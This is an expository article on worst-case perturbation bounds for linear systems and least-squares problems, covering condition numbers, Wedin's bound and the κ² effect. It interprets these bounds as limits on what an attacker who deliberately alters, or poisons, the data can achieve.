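# Worst-case perturbation bounds for linear systems and least squares, and what they say about deliberate changes to the data

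## Linear systems, least squares and errors in their data

A perturbation bound is a limit on how far the solution of a mathematical problem can move when its data change by a given amount. Numerical analysts, who study how to compute with inexact numbers, have derived such bounds since the 1940s to judge how far to trust a computer's answers. Two of the basic problems they study are systems of linear equations and least squares, the standard way of fitting a line or another linear formula to data. They were mostly concerned with accidental errors, but data can also come from people with a reason to falsify them, and it is not obvious whether a bound on the effect of the worst accidental error is a good guide to what such people can do.

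### A line through three readings

A linear system is a set of equations Ax = b, where A is a known matrix with m rows and n columns, b is a known vector of m numbers and x holds the n unknowns. For example, suppose an instrument reads 1 at time −1 and 4 at time 1. The straight line through both readings has two unknowns, its height x₁ at time 0 and its slope x₂. The equations are x₁ − x₂ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ = 4, and the only solution is x = (2.5, 1.5).

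With a third reading, 4 at time 0, no straight line passes through all three points. The matrix A now has the rows (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and b = (1, 4, 4). The least-squares solution is the x that minimizes the length ‖r‖ of the residual r = b − Ax, where ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of r. Here x = (3, 1.5), so the line takes the values 1.5, 3 and 4.5, and the residual is (−0.5, 1, −0.5), of length about 1.22.

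The shortest residual is perpendicular to every column of A, which gives the solution x = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀb, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. This formula requires full column rank, meaning no column of A is a linear combination of the others. The matrix A† = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ is the pseudoinverse of A, and it equals the ordinary inverse when A is square and invertible. In the example, the rows of A† are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (−1/2, 0, 1/2). The fitted height is therefore the average of the readings, and the slope is half the difference between the last and first readings, so someone who can falsify only the middle reading cannot change the slope.

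### Norms, singular values and κ

Let E be a change to A and f a change to b. The length ‖f‖ measures the size of f, and there are two common measures of size for matrices. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is √5 ≈ 2.24 for the 3×2 matrix above. The spectral norm, written ‖A‖, is the most that A can stretch a vector of length 1. For the same matrix it is √3 ≈ 1.73, since A turns (1, 0) into (1, 1, 1) and stretches no other unit vector further. Both measures are normwise, meaning they reduce the whole change to one number regardless of which entries changed. For example, adding 0.1 to a single entry of A and adding about 0.041 to all six are changes of equal size in either norm.

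Every matrix of full column rank has n perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, vₙ that it stretches by factors σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σₙ, called its singular values. It sends each vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ, where the uᵢ are also perpendicular unit vectors. In the example, v₁ = (1, 0) with σ₁ = √3, and v₂ = (0, 1) with σ₂ = √2. The spectral norm of the matrix is σ₁. The pseudoinverse reverses the stretching by sending each uᵢ to vᵢ/σᵢ, and it sends anything perpendicular to all the uᵢ to zero. Its spectral norm is therefore 1/σₙ, about 0.71 in the example. The matrix condition number κ = σ₁/σₙ is about 1.22 here, which is small enough to be harmless.

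If the clock starts earlier, so that the same three readings fall at times 10, 11 and 12, the fitted line stays the same. But x₁ is the line's height at time 0, which is now far outside the data, and x = (−13.5, 1.5). The two columns of A are now nearly parallel. The singular values are about 19.2 and 0.128, κ is about 150, and ‖A†‖ is about 7.8.

Three changes to b, each of length 0.1, have very different effects on this solution:

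- Raising the readings in proportion to 10, 11 and 12 moves x by 0.005.
- Adding roughly (0.075, 0.004, −0.066), which lifts the first reading and lowers the last, moves x by 0.78, about 150 times as far.
- Adding a multiple of (1, −2, 1), the direction of the residual, does not move x at all.

### The condition number of a problem

The phrase "condition number" goes back to a 1948 paper by Alan Turing on errors in solving linear equations, as Bürgisser and Cucker (2013), in *Condition*, recount; John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine found similar results independently. The general notion applies to any problem, not only to matrices. Let g be the function that turns data d into a solution g(d). Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, gives the relative version, which takes the largest value of

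‖g(d + Δd) − g(d)‖ / (δ‖g(d)‖)

over all changes with ‖Δd‖ ≤ δ‖d‖, and then lets δ shrink to zero. In words, it is the largest ratio of relative output change to relative input change, for very small changes. Higham credits the general theory to a 1966 paper by John Rice, whose definition, according to *Which constraints of a numerical problem cause ill-conditioning?* (2023), covers maps between any two spaces that have a notion of distance.

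If g is differentiable, the condition number is the norm of the matrix of partial derivatives, multiplied by ‖d‖/‖g(d)‖ in the relative version. Grcar (2010), in *Nuclear Norms of Rank 2 Matrices for Spectral Condition Numbers*, adds that no smaller bound is possible, because at every d some arbitrarily small change produces the full effect, up to higher-order terms. This matters a good deal for deliberate changes. A bound with this property is called an attained bound.

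κ is a narrower thing. Higham notes that it is, strictly, the condition number for inverting a matrix. It also serves for the square system Ax = b, exactly if only A counts as data and approximately if b does too. In least squares the two can part company in either direction. With the clock started early, κ is 150, yet a relative change in b can enlarge to at most 3.3 times its size in x, by Grcar's formula ‖b‖/(σₙ‖x‖). The solution moves a long way, but it was long to begin with. Grcar also works through a 3×2 problem where κ is only 10 and the condition number with respect to changes in A is 35.2. There the residual is as long as the fitted part Ax, and a long residual adds sensitivity that κ alone misses.

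### Where errors in the data come from

The oldest source of error is measurement, since a scale displays only a few digits. The second is rounding, since a computer keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. Rounding errors arise during the calculation, but numerical analysts can treat them as errors in the data, because for many algorithms the computed answer is the exact answer to a slightly different problem. The backward error is the size of the smallest change to the data that makes the computed answer exact. Multiplying it by the condition number gives a rough estimate of the error in the answer. Lotz and Noferini (2019), in *Wilkinson's bus*, give the example of a backward error of 10⁻¹⁶ and a condition number of 100, which leaves about 14 trustworthy digits.

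The lecture notes *On the Condition of Numerical Problems and the Numbers that Measure It* give inaccurate data and this backward analysis as the two main reasons for studying changes to data, and do not list deliberate alteration. The least-squares theory has the same origin. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) describes how Gene Golub and James Wilkinson proved their perturbation theorem in 1966, a year after Golub proposed a new algorithm, and how the theorem gave a somewhat disappointing answer to the question of whether that algorithm avoided the numerical weakness of the old one.

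Deliberate alteration differs from measurement error and rounding error because someone picks E or f for its effect on the solution, and can do so after looking at A and b. Measurement error is often fairly close to random. Rounding error is not random, as Lotz and Noferini point out, but nobody chooses it for its effect on the solution. Machine-learning researchers call deliberate alteration data poisoning when the altered data are used to fit a model. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, imagine a medical model that pools sensor readings from many patients, where an attacker who controls a few devices submits false readings.

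### Budget, knowledge and goal

To analyse an attack on the data, we need to specify what the attacker is trying to do and what they can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. For a linear problem, the capabilities can mostly be described by a budget, which specifies which data the attacker can change and by how much.

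Researchers limit the attacker's changes in ways that are hard to compare. Liu, Carr and Sun (2024), in *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Linear System Solvers from a Data Poisoning Perspective*, let the attacker change A by any E of norm at most ε and keep b fixed. Sofer, Shaked and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers*, keep A fixed and let the attacker change b by an f of limited size. Jagielski and colleagues limit the number of rows the attacker can add to the data, not the norm of the change, and the new rows can take any values within the normal range. They remark that earlier work rarely lets the attacker control more than 20% of the data.

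Attackers differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows A, b and the fitting method. The black-box attacker of Jagielski and colleagues knows the method and what the columns mean, but has to plan the attack on a substitute data set. Liu and colleagues instead distinguish attackers by whether they can see the test data on which the victim will judge the fitted model. An attacker who can't see the test data makes κ of the altered matrix as large as the budget allows, in the hope that a badly conditioned matrix will lead to bad predictions.

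An attacker may want to push x as far as possible in any direction, force one particular x, or shift a single coefficient. The target may also be the predictions. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish attacks that spoil predictions indiscriminately from attacks that spoil a chosen few and leave the others intact. These goals call for different changes to the data. In the early-clock regression, an attacker might care only about the line's height at time 11. The change that moved x by 0.78 shifts that height by only 0.004, because the errors in x₁ and x₂ almost cancel there. Raising all three readings equally, with the same total length of 0.1, shifts it by 0.058.

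### Two views of worst-case bounds

Liu and colleagues see a gap in what the classical bounds tell us about deliberate changes to the data. They write that existing work mainly derives worst-case bounds in theory, often for one specific solver (the algorithm that computes x), and that when the change is intentional, one also needs to know how different solvers react to different kinds of change. They then tested several solvers experimentally. Their point has some merit, because a bound on how far x moves doesn't measure how many extra steps a solver needs or the error on new data. Sofer and colleagues make a related criticism of research on iterative optimizers, algorithms that approach a solution step by step. They say that research on the robustness of these algorithms has traditionally dealt with noise and outliers that do not depend on the input, and that the usual remedies typically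 don't account for changes tailored to it.

The other view is that a worst-case bound describes deliberate changes and is, if anything, a poor fit for accidents. The bound covers every change within the budget, including the most harmful one, which is what an attacker tries to find. Lotz and Noferini compare the worst-case condition number with a stochastic one, which replaces the largest effect with the average effect of a random change, and observe that the worst case tends to be too pessimistic in practice. They repeat a remark attributed to Wilkinson about the theoretical instability of Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear systems: "Anyone that unlucky has already been run over by a bus." *Average-Case Perturbations and Smooth Condition Numbers* (2008) makes the same point geometrically, assuming that only a few directions of change have drastic effects. An attacker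 who can compute those directions can choose one deliberately instead of relying on chance.

Sofer and colleagues prove that the most an attacker limited to ‖f‖ ≤ ε can move a least-squares solution is ‖A†‖ε. (Their printed inequality squares only the left side; this is the corrected form.) In the early-clock regression, this maximum is the 0.78 found above. Grcar reports that when Per-Åke Wedin derived the standard least-squares bound in 1973, he also gave a change to A that attains the bound's leading term. *Characterization of the Basin of Convexity for Multi-Snapshot Spike Deconvolution* (2026) gives separate error bounds for random and adversarial noise, and constructs a worst-case noise to show that the adversarial bound is sharp. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), which studies predictors that retain some sensitivity to irrelevant features, also contrasts the two cases: "random testing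 averages the residue, while the adversary aligns with it".

The two positions are closer than they look. Liu and colleagues include a worst-case bound and call it useful for assessing what a poisoning attack might do. Part of the gap they describe may come from the choice of output, since one can define a condition number for a prediction as easily as for x. Even the number of steps an iterative solver takes often has a bound in terms of the condition number, according to *On the Condition of Numerical Problems*. But the argument from the definition is strongest for an attacker who knows everything, has a budget in the same norm as the bound and wants only to move x. Vassilev and colleagues concede that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, and that the main reason for studying it is to test systems against worst-case adversaries. For an attacker who can falsify three rows, has seen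 half the data and cares about one prediction, the classical bound may hold but be far too high, or it may limit a quantity the attacker does not care about.

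## How far a small change can move the solution of a square linear system

A square system Ax = b with an invertible matrix A is the simplest case because its solution leaves no residual. There are separate bounds on the effect of changing A and the effect of changing b, and both multiply the relative size of the change by κ, the condition number of A. An attacker can always come close to the bound by changing A, but often can't by changing b.

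### The bound for a change in A

Suppose an attacker replaces A by A + E, where ‖E‖ ≤ ε‖A‖, and leaves b alone. The new solution x̂ satisfies (A + E)x̂ = b. Subtracting Ax = b gives A(x̂ − x) = −Ex̂, so

x̂ − x = −A⁻¹Ex̂.

The matrix E stretches x̂ by a factor of at most ε‖A‖ = εσ₁, and A⁻¹ stretches the result by at most 1/σₙ. The two factors multiply to κε, so

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ κε‖x̂‖.

This is already a perturbation bound, although it measures the error relative to the changed solution x̂. *The random matrix hard edge* (Forrester, Rahman and Shen, 2026) states it in this form. In *Numerical Matrix Analysis*, Ipsen (2009) prefers such bounds because they are easier to derive and can be computed. This is also the version that the victim of an attack could use, because the victim has x̂ but not x.

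To measure the error against x instead, note that ‖x̂‖ ≤ ‖x‖ + ‖x̂ − x‖. Substituting this and collecting terms gives (1 − κε)‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ κε‖x‖. If κε is below 1, we can divide:

‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖ ≤ κε/(1 − κε).

The condition κε < 1 also guarantees that x̂ exists. We can write A + E as A(I + A⁻¹E), where I is the identity matrix and ‖A⁻¹E‖ ≤ κε. A matrix I + F is invertible whenever ‖F‖ < 1, because F then shortens every nonzero vector v, so Fv cannot equal −v. The lecture notes *Error and Sensitivity Analysis for Systems of Linear Equations* start from this lemma.

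Once κε reaches 1, some allowed change leaves the matrix singular. Ipsen's textbook opens with a system of two equations whose solution is (−27, 30). Changing one coefficient from 0.3 to 1/3 leaves the system with no solution. The change is about 5% of ‖A‖ and κ is about 38, so κε is about 1.95.

### A change that attains the bound

For the bound to be tight, E has to stretch the solution as much as its norm allows and send it in the direction uₙ, where A⁻¹ stretches most. The following matrix does this:

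E = −ε‖A‖uₙxᵀ/‖x‖.

The entry of uₙxᵀ in row i and column j is the i-th entry of uₙ times the j-th entry of x. E maps x to −ε‖A‖‖x‖uₙ and every vector perpendicular to x to zero, and its norm is ε‖A‖.

To find x̂, let t = xᵀx̂/‖x‖, the component of x̂ along x. Then Ex̂ = −ε‖A‖t uₙ. Since A⁻¹uₙ = vₙ/σₙ, the equation for x̂ − x becomes

x̂ = x + κεt vₙ.

Let φ be the angle between x and vₙ. Taking the component of both sides along x gives t = ‖x‖ + κεt cos φ, so t = ‖x‖/(1 − κε cos φ). The relative change in the solution is therefore exactly

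‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖ = κε/(1 − κε cos φ).

The attacker can always make φ at most 90° by flipping the signs of uₙ and vₙ together. If x lies along vₙ, then cos φ = 1 and the change equals the bound. If x is perpendicular to vₙ, the change is κε, which is 1 − κε times the bound. For κε = 0.1, these changes are 11.1% and 10%. As ε shrinks, the relative difference between them goes to zero, so E attains the bound to first order for every x.

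In *Condition Numbers and Their Condition Numbers* (1995), Desmond Higham builds essentially this matrix in a proof, for more general norms. Because of this matrix, κ is the exact condition number when only A can change, and no right-hand side makes the system robust to an attacker who can change A.

Moler (2017), in *What is the Condition Number of a Matrix?*, says that the estimate from κ of the error in a computed inverse is rarely tight, but that no better one is possible. For solving Ax = b, the E above rules out a better estimate.

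### The bound for a change in b

Now suppose the attacker leaves A alone and replaces b by b + f. Then A(x̂ − x) = f, so the limit already given for least squares, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖f‖/σₙ, holds here too, and a change f along uₙ attains it. There is no denominator this time and no condition on the size of f. To get a relative version, use ‖b‖ = ‖Ax‖ ≤ σ₁‖x‖, which gives

‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖ ≤ κ‖f‖/‖b‖.

The last step can make the bound much looser, because ‖b‖ equals σ₁‖x‖ only if x lies in the direction that A stretches most. The textbook chapter *Conditioning of linear systems* correctly states that the inequality becomes an equality for some choices of b and f, but an attacker limited to a small change must work with roughly the b already given.

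For a given b, the largest possible ratio of the relative change in x to the relative change in b is

‖b‖/(σₙ‖x‖).

This ratio was 3.3 in the early-clock regression, where κ was 150. In a square system it equals κ when b lies along u₁, equals 1 when b lies along uₙ, and is between 1 and κ for any other b.

Numerical analysts call this ratio the effective condition number. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Tony Chan and David Foulser, who argued that for suitable b the solution can be much less sensitive than κ suggests. Their formula was slightly different. It multiplies σₖ/σₙ by the length of b divided by the length of its projection onto the span of uₖ, …, uₙ. Banoczi, Chiu and colleagues prove in *The Influence of the Right-Hand Side on the Accuracy* that the result is never smaller than ‖b‖/(σₙ‖x‖) and can exceed κ. For A = diag(3, −1), κ is 3, but the formula with k = 2 gives √((b₁/b₂)²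 + 1), which grows without limit as b₂ shrinks. If b lies along a single uᵢ, Chan and Foulser's number is σᵢ/σₙ, as *A fast and accurate algorithm for solving Bernstein-Vandermonde linear systems* points out, and this equals the exact ratio.

For most right-hand sides the exact ratio is small. Jiao (2023), in *Optimal Solutions of Well-Posed Linear Systems via Low-Precision Right-Preconditioned GMRES*, writes b as ‖b‖(c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ) and shows that the ratio equals

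1/√(Σ(cᵢσₙ/σᵢ)²).

The ratio can be large only if b has only small components along uₙ and the other directions with small singular values. If b has equal components along all n directions, the ratio is at most √n. For 100 unknowns, this bound is 10, even if κ is 10¹².

Banoczi and colleagues saw the same thing in practice. They tried random right-hand sides with sixteen test matrices with κ between 10⁵ and 10⁷, and the ratio exceeded 5 in only three cases. They suspected their random number generator might be responsible, but Jiao's formula suggests it was not.

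### Why a fortunate b does not protect against changes in A

A low effective condition number does not guarantee a small error in the computed solution. Banoczi and colleagues solved systems in single precision, which keeps about seven digits, and compared right-hand sides along uₙ with right-hand sides along u₁. If the effective condition number governed the error, the errors for uₙ should have been smaller by a factor of about κ. They did tend to be smaller, but usually by much less than that. For one matrix with κ of about 1.6 million, a standard solver left a relative error of order 0.1 even though the effective condition number was 1.

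This is because a general-purpose solver makes rounding errors that amount to changes in both A and b. A solver built for one type of matrix can avoid this. The Bernstein-Vandermonde paper reports an algorithm whose accuracy does follow Chan and Foulser's number.

The algebra explains why changes in A are different. To first order, changing A by E has the same effect as changing b by −Ex. The length of Ex can be as large as ε‖A‖‖x‖, so relative to ‖b‖ the equivalent change in b has size

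ε · σ₁‖x‖/‖b‖.

In the worst case, a relative change of ε in A is equivalent to a relative change of εσ₁‖x‖/‖b‖ in b. Multiplying this by the effective condition number ‖b‖/(σₙ‖x‖) gives κε, whatever b is. The factor σ₁‖x‖/‖b‖ is the condition number of the reverse problem, computing Ax from x, and Jiao describes the constant product of the two condition numbers as a conservation law. If b makes the system insensitive to changes in b, then x is long compared with b, and a small relative change in A can be equivalent to a large relative change in b.

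An attacker may also be able to change both. Higham shows that the condition number is then the sum of the two separate ones,

κ + ‖b‖/(σₙ‖x‖),

which is at least κ and at most 2κ. Both parts of the worst change push along uₙ, so their effects add up. Being able to change b as well as A therefore at most doubles the damage, to first order.

### A system with two equations

Let A = diag(1, 0.01), which has κ = 100. The equations are x₁ = b₁ and 0.01x₂ = b₂, and the sensitive directions u₂ and v₂ are both (0, 1). Let the budget be ε = 0.001, or 0.1% of the norm of whatever the attacker changes. Then κε = 0.1, and the bound for changes in A is 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%.

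In the first example, b = (1, 0), so x = (1, 0). The attacker's matrix E has a single nonzero entry, −0.001 in the lower left corner. The second equation changes from 0.01x₂ = 0 to −0.001x₁ + 0.01x₂ = 0, which gives x₂ = 0.1 and moves the solution by 10%. This is slightly less than the worst case, because the attacker chose E using x, but E acts on x̂. Replacing x by x̂ in the formula for E raises the displacement to 10.05%.

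If instead b = (0, 0.01), then x = (0, 1). This time E has −0.001 in the lower right corner, so the second equation becomes 0.009x₂ = 0.01. This gives x₂ = 1.111, a change of 11.1%, which equals the bound. The change exceeds 10% by 1.1 points because E lengthens x without changing its direction, and E then acts on the longer vector.

The same budget applied to b gives very different results:

| b | x | Worst change in A | Worst change in b | Both together |
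|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | about 10% | 10% | about 20% |
| (0, 0.01) | (0, 1) | 11.1% | 0.1% | 11.2% |

For b = (0, 0.01), the effective condition number is 1, so an attacker who can alter only b can barely move the solution. However, a change in A does the most harm for this same b.

The same contrast occurs with matrices that are not diagonal. One example is the line through two of the early-clock readings, 1 at time 10 and 4 at time 12, which has height −14 at time 0 and slope 1.5. Here κ is about 123, and x lies within one degree of v₂. A change of 0.1% in b moves x by at most 0.23%, while the worst change E of 0.1% in A moves it by 14.0%. However, most of E is in the column of ones, which comes from the formula for a straight line and not from any instrument, so someone who can falsify only the recorded times cannot make this change.

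### Why the worst change has rank one

A matrix has rank one if all its columns are multiples of a single column. The E constructed above has this form, and there is a simple reason why no other form does better. The changed system is Ax̂ + Ex̂ = b, so E affects the solution only through the one vector Ex̂. Suppose some E produces x̂. The rank-one matrix

(Ex̂)x̂ᵀ/‖x̂‖²

sends x̂ to the same place, so it produces the same solution. Its norm is ‖Ex̂‖/‖x̂‖, which is at most ‖E‖. Anything that the original E did to vectors perpendicular to x̂ made no difference. Banoczi and colleagues use the same matrix as the smallest change in A that accounts for a given computed solution.

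Two changes of equal norm can therefore have very different effects. Multiplying all of A by 1.001 changes it by the full 0.1% allowed but moves x by only 0.1%. Jiao gives a natural example, a standard matrix for solving the Poisson equation on a grid. All its nonzero entries have the same relative rounding error, so the error does not spoil the solution even when κ is large.

In the spectral norm, other changes can be as bad as the rank-one change. The norm measures only the largest stretch, so E can also act on directions perpendicular to x̂ without increasing its norm. Higham uses this to show that requiring E to be symmetric (equal to its own transpose) does not lower the condition number in the spectral norm. In the example with b = (1, 0), the attacker can put −0.001 in both off-diagonal corners, and x still moves by 10%. So checking that a symmetric A is still symmetric gives no protection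 against the worst change. In the Frobenius norm, every altered entry adds to the size of E, so the rank-one change is strictly the smallest, but a symmetric change with the same effect needs to be at most √2 times as large.

### What the attacker has to know

To build E, the attacker needs uₙ and the direction of x. The attacker also needs the smallest singular value σₙ to tell how far x will move and whether κε is still below 1, although σₙ does not appear in the formula. An attacker who has A and b can compute all of this with standard software, but one who has only A can find uₙ and σₙ and has to guess x, perhaps from an earlier solution of a similar system.

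The attack works even with rough guesses of uₙ and the direction of x. If the guesses are off by angles θ and ψ respectively, the relative change in the solution is still at least κε cos θ cos ψ to first order. If both are off by 30°, the attack keeps at least 75% of its effect. If several singular values are nearly as small as σₙ, uₙ may be hard to identify precisely, but then the neighbouring directions do almost as much damage. Without any such information, the attacker would have to try changes more or less at random, and the lecture notes *Error Bounds for Linear Systems of Equations* warn that trial perturbations can miss a small class of damaging ones.

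An attacker needs to know less to choose the worst change to b than to choose the worst change to A. The worst f points along uₙ for every b, so an attacker who knows A can choose it before seeing b. It moves the solution by ‖f‖/σₙ along vₙ, and b affects only how large that distance is relative to ‖x‖.

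## Least squares, Wedin's bound and the squared condition number

A least-squares problem with more equations than unknowns usually leaves a residual, and a change in A can turn part of that residual into a change in x. This effect, which square systems don't have, grows with the square of κ, so an attacker can sometimes do far more harm to a least-squares fit than to a square system with the same κ.

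### How κ² entered the theory

For about 150 years, people solved least-squares problems through the normal equations AᵀAx = Aᵀb, which say that the residual is perpendicular to the columns of A. The singular values of AᵀA are σ₁², …, σₙ², so its condition number is κ², where κ is the condition number of A. If κ is 10⁵, then κ² is 10¹⁰, and a solution computed with 16 digits may have only six correct ones.

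Golub's 1965 algorithm never forms AᵀA, but κ² still appears in his 1966 theorem with Wilkinson. The theorem compares exact solutions of nearby problems, so it applies whatever the algorithm. Golub and Wilkinson concluded that κ² was "still relevant to some extent", and Grcar recounts that Abraham van der Sluis later called the discovery "something of a shock". According to *Make the most of what you have*, the error of a good solver grows in proportion to κ when the residual is small and to κ² when it is large.

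The 1966 bound was hard to interpret because Golub and Wilkinson had assumed a particular scaling of the problem. Åke Björck derived a clearer one in 1967 from a larger linear system with both r and x as unknowns. Wedin's 1973 paper started from the pseudoinverse and gave a bound for changes of finite size, where Golub and Wilkinson had only a first-order estimate. In 1975 van der Sluis simplified the leading term, explained it geometrically, and added a lower bound, which Grcar, in *Optimal Sensitivity Analysis of Linear Least Squares*, describes as the only one in the earlier literature. The lower bound shows that σ₁/σₙ² has to be part of the condition number, because some changes to the data do that much harm. An upper bound containing κ² could not show this, since it might be too pessimistic.

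### The first-order change

Replace A by A + tE and b by b + tf, where t is a small number. The lecture notes *Sensitivity of Linear Least Squares* start from the normal equations of the changed problem,

(A + tE)ᵀ(A + tE)x(t) = (A + tE)ᵀ(b + tf).

For small t the changed matrix still has full column rank, so x(t) is unique and varies smoothly. Differentiating both sides at t = 0 gives

EᵀAx + AᵀEx + AᵀAx′ = Eᵀb + Aᵀf.

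Since Eᵀb − EᵀAx = Eᵀr, we can solve for x′. For small E and f, the change in the solution is therefore

x̂ − x ≈ (AᵀA)⁻¹Eᵀr − A†Ex + A†f.

The last two terms are the same as for square systems, with A† in place of A⁻¹, and A† stretches a vector by at most 1/σₙ. The first term is new, and it produces the κ² because it contains (AᵀA)⁻¹, whose norm is 1/σₙ².

An attacker who wants to make the first term as large as possible, with a change of norm δ, can use

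E = δrvₙᵀ/‖r‖.

Then Eᵀr = δ‖r‖vₙ, and x moves by δ‖r‖/σₙ² along vₙ. Avₙ is the shortest vector that the columns of A can produce from a unit vector of coefficients, and the attacker adds a little of the residual to it. The columns can then fit a small part of the residual, which they could not do before. Because Avₙ is so short, this fit requires a large coefficient along vₙ, so x moves far.

Grcar isolates the effect with an example based on one in Gene Golub and Charles Van Loan's textbook. In one version, A has the rows (1, 0), (0, 0.01) and (0, 0), and b = (1, 0, 1). The singular values of A are 1 and 0.01, so κ = 100. The least squares solution is x = (1, 0), and the residual is r = (0, 0, 1).

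Now change the zero in the third row and second column to 10⁻⁶. The two columns are still perpendicular, so x₂ is the product of the second column with b, divided by the squared length of that column:

x₂ = 10⁻⁶/(10⁻⁴ + 10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.01.

A change of one part in a million in A has moved x by 1%, which is κ² = 10,000 times as much. If b = (1, 0, 0) instead, the solution is the same but the residual is zero, and this change to A has no effect. The most harmful change of the same size is then to put −10⁻⁶ in the second row and first column, as in a square system, and it moves x by only about 0.01%.

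### The sensitivity matrix

The first-order formula has three terms, and an attacker who can alter both A and b would like them all to push in the same direction. To find the best combination, choose a unit vector w and ask how far x can move along w. Let p = (AᵀA)⁻¹w and q = Ap. Multiplying the first-order formula by wᵀ gives

wᵀ(x̂ − x) ≈ pᵀEᵀr − qᵀEx + qᵀf.

This is a weighted sum of the entries of E and f. The weights on E form the matrix G = rpᵀ − qxᵀ, and the weights on f form the vector q. Suppose the attacker's budget is ‖E‖_F² + ‖f‖² ≤ δ², where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The attacker maximizes the movement along w by making every change proportional to its weight, which gives a movement of δ√(‖G‖_F² + ‖q‖²).

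The squared Frobenius norm of G is

‖r‖²‖p‖² + ‖q‖²‖x‖² − 2(rᵀq)(pᵀx).

The cross term vanishes because rᵀq = rᵀAp and Aᵀr = 0. Adding ‖q‖² for the weights on f, and writing p and q in terms of w, gives a squared length of wᵀMw, where

M = ‖r‖²(AᵀA)⁻² + (‖x‖² + 1)(AᵀA)⁻¹.

This is the sensitivity matrix. Its eigenvectors are the vᵢ, and the eigenvalue for vᵢ is ‖r‖²/σᵢ⁴ + (‖x‖² + 1)/σᵢ². The largest one belongs to vₙ, so the furthest that x can move in any direction is, to first order,

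(δ/σₙ)√(‖r‖²/σₙ² + ‖x‖² + 1).

Grcar attributes this formula to a 1996 paper by Serge Gratton, who allowed different weights on the changes to A and to b. The weights matter because A and b may be in different units, and rescaling one affects which changes to A and b count as equally large. If the attacker can alter only A, the 1 under the square root disappears.

Setting w = vₙ also tells us what the worst change looks like. E is proportional to

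rvₙᵀ/σₙ² − uₙxᵀ/σₙ

and f is proportional to uₙ/σₙ, with the same constant of proportionality. The first part of E works through the residual. The second part has the form of the worst change for a square system, and f is the worst change to b. All of them push x along vₙ. Unlike in a square system, the best E generally has rank two, and the attacker needs σₙ to get the proportions right, as well as uₙ, vₙ, x and r.

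In the 3×2 example with b = (1, 0, 1), M is diagonal with entries 3 and about 10⁸. Their square roots are about 1.7 and 10,001, so the attacker can move x about six thousand times as far along v₂ as along v₁. In the early-clock regression, with readings at times 10, 11 and 12, the largest amplification is about 130, so a combined change of length 0.01 in A and b can move x by about 1.3. A change of the same length in b alone can move x by at most 0.078. The trace of M also gives the average squared effect of random changes, and wᵀMw gives the worst effect on a single coefficient if w points along that coefficient.

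### Wedin's bound

A first-order formula does not say how small the changes must be for it to be reliable. Wedin's theorem does not have this limitation. The version that numerical analysts usually quote comes from Nicholas Higham's textbook *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*. Suppose A has full column rank, x is not zero, ‖E‖ ≤ ε‖A‖, ‖f‖ ≤ ε‖b‖ and κε < 1. Then

‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖ ≤ κε/(1 − κε) · (2 + (κ + 1)‖r‖/(‖A‖‖x‖)).

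Daužickaitė, Freitag and colleagues (2026) use the theorem in *Revisiting the role of reorthogonalisation in LSQR* to bound the error of an iterative least-squares solver. They also assume that A + E has full rank, but this follows from the other assumptions. A change E can lower the smallest singular value by at most ‖E‖, so σₙ(A + E) ≥ (1 − κε)σₙ > 0.

The proof is short. Since A + E has full column rank, (A + E)†(A + E)x = x. Subtracting this from x̂ = (A + E)†(b + f) gives

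x̂ − x = (A + E)†(r − Ex + f).

The pseudoinverse on the right has norm at most 1/((1 − κε)σₙ). The length of Ex is at most ε‖A‖‖x‖, and the length of f is at most ε‖b‖, which is at most ε(‖A‖‖x‖ + ‖r‖).

The remaining vector, r, need not be small. However, (A + E)† sends to zero everything perpendicular to the columns of A + E, and r is perpendicular to the columns of A. The column spaces of the two matrices have the same dimension, and the sine of the largest angle between them is at most κε. So only a part of r with length at most κε‖r‖ has any effect. Adding the three lengths gives

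‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε/((1 − κε)σₙ) · (κ‖r‖ + ‖r‖ + 2‖A‖‖x‖),

and dividing by ‖x‖ gives the bound. The 2 in the theorem has one contribution from E and one from f. For an attacker who can change only A, the factor in brackets becomes 1 + κ‖r‖/(‖A‖‖x‖).

If κε is at most 0.1, the bound simplifies to

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ 2.23κε(‖x‖ + κ‖r‖/‖A‖),

which is the form in *Make the most of what you have*.

For the 3×2 example with ε = 10⁻⁶, Wedin's bound on the change in x is 1.03%, and altering the single entry changed x by 1%. The attacker can get closer to the bound by also putting −10⁻⁶ in the second row and first column of E. The spectral norm of E stays at 10⁻⁶, because the two entries are in different rows and columns, and x moves by 1.01%. Adding 1.41 × 10⁻⁶ to the second entry of b raises this to 1.024%, so the bound exceeds the worst case by less than 1%. With b = (1, 0, 0), the bound falls to 0.02%, and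 an attacker who changes both A and b can reach it almost exactly.

Higham's theorem has a companion bound for the residual:

‖r̂ − r‖ ≤ (2κ + 1)ε‖b‖.

The bound for the residual contains no κ². Björck discovered this in 1967, and according to Grcar (2010), in *Spectral Condition Numbers of Orthogonal Projections and Full Rank Linear Least Squares*, it was as surprising as the appearance of κ² in the bound for x. The explanation is geometric, since the residual is the part of b perpendicular to the column space. Tilting that space by an angle with sine at most κε changes the perpendicular part by at most κε‖b‖, and the perturbation f of b adds at most ε‖b‖. This argument gives the coefficient κ + 1, so the textbook's 2κ + 1 is almost twice as large as necessary.

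Grcar has a sharper estimate for changes in A alone,

(‖E‖/σₙ)√(‖r‖² + σₙ²‖x‖²),

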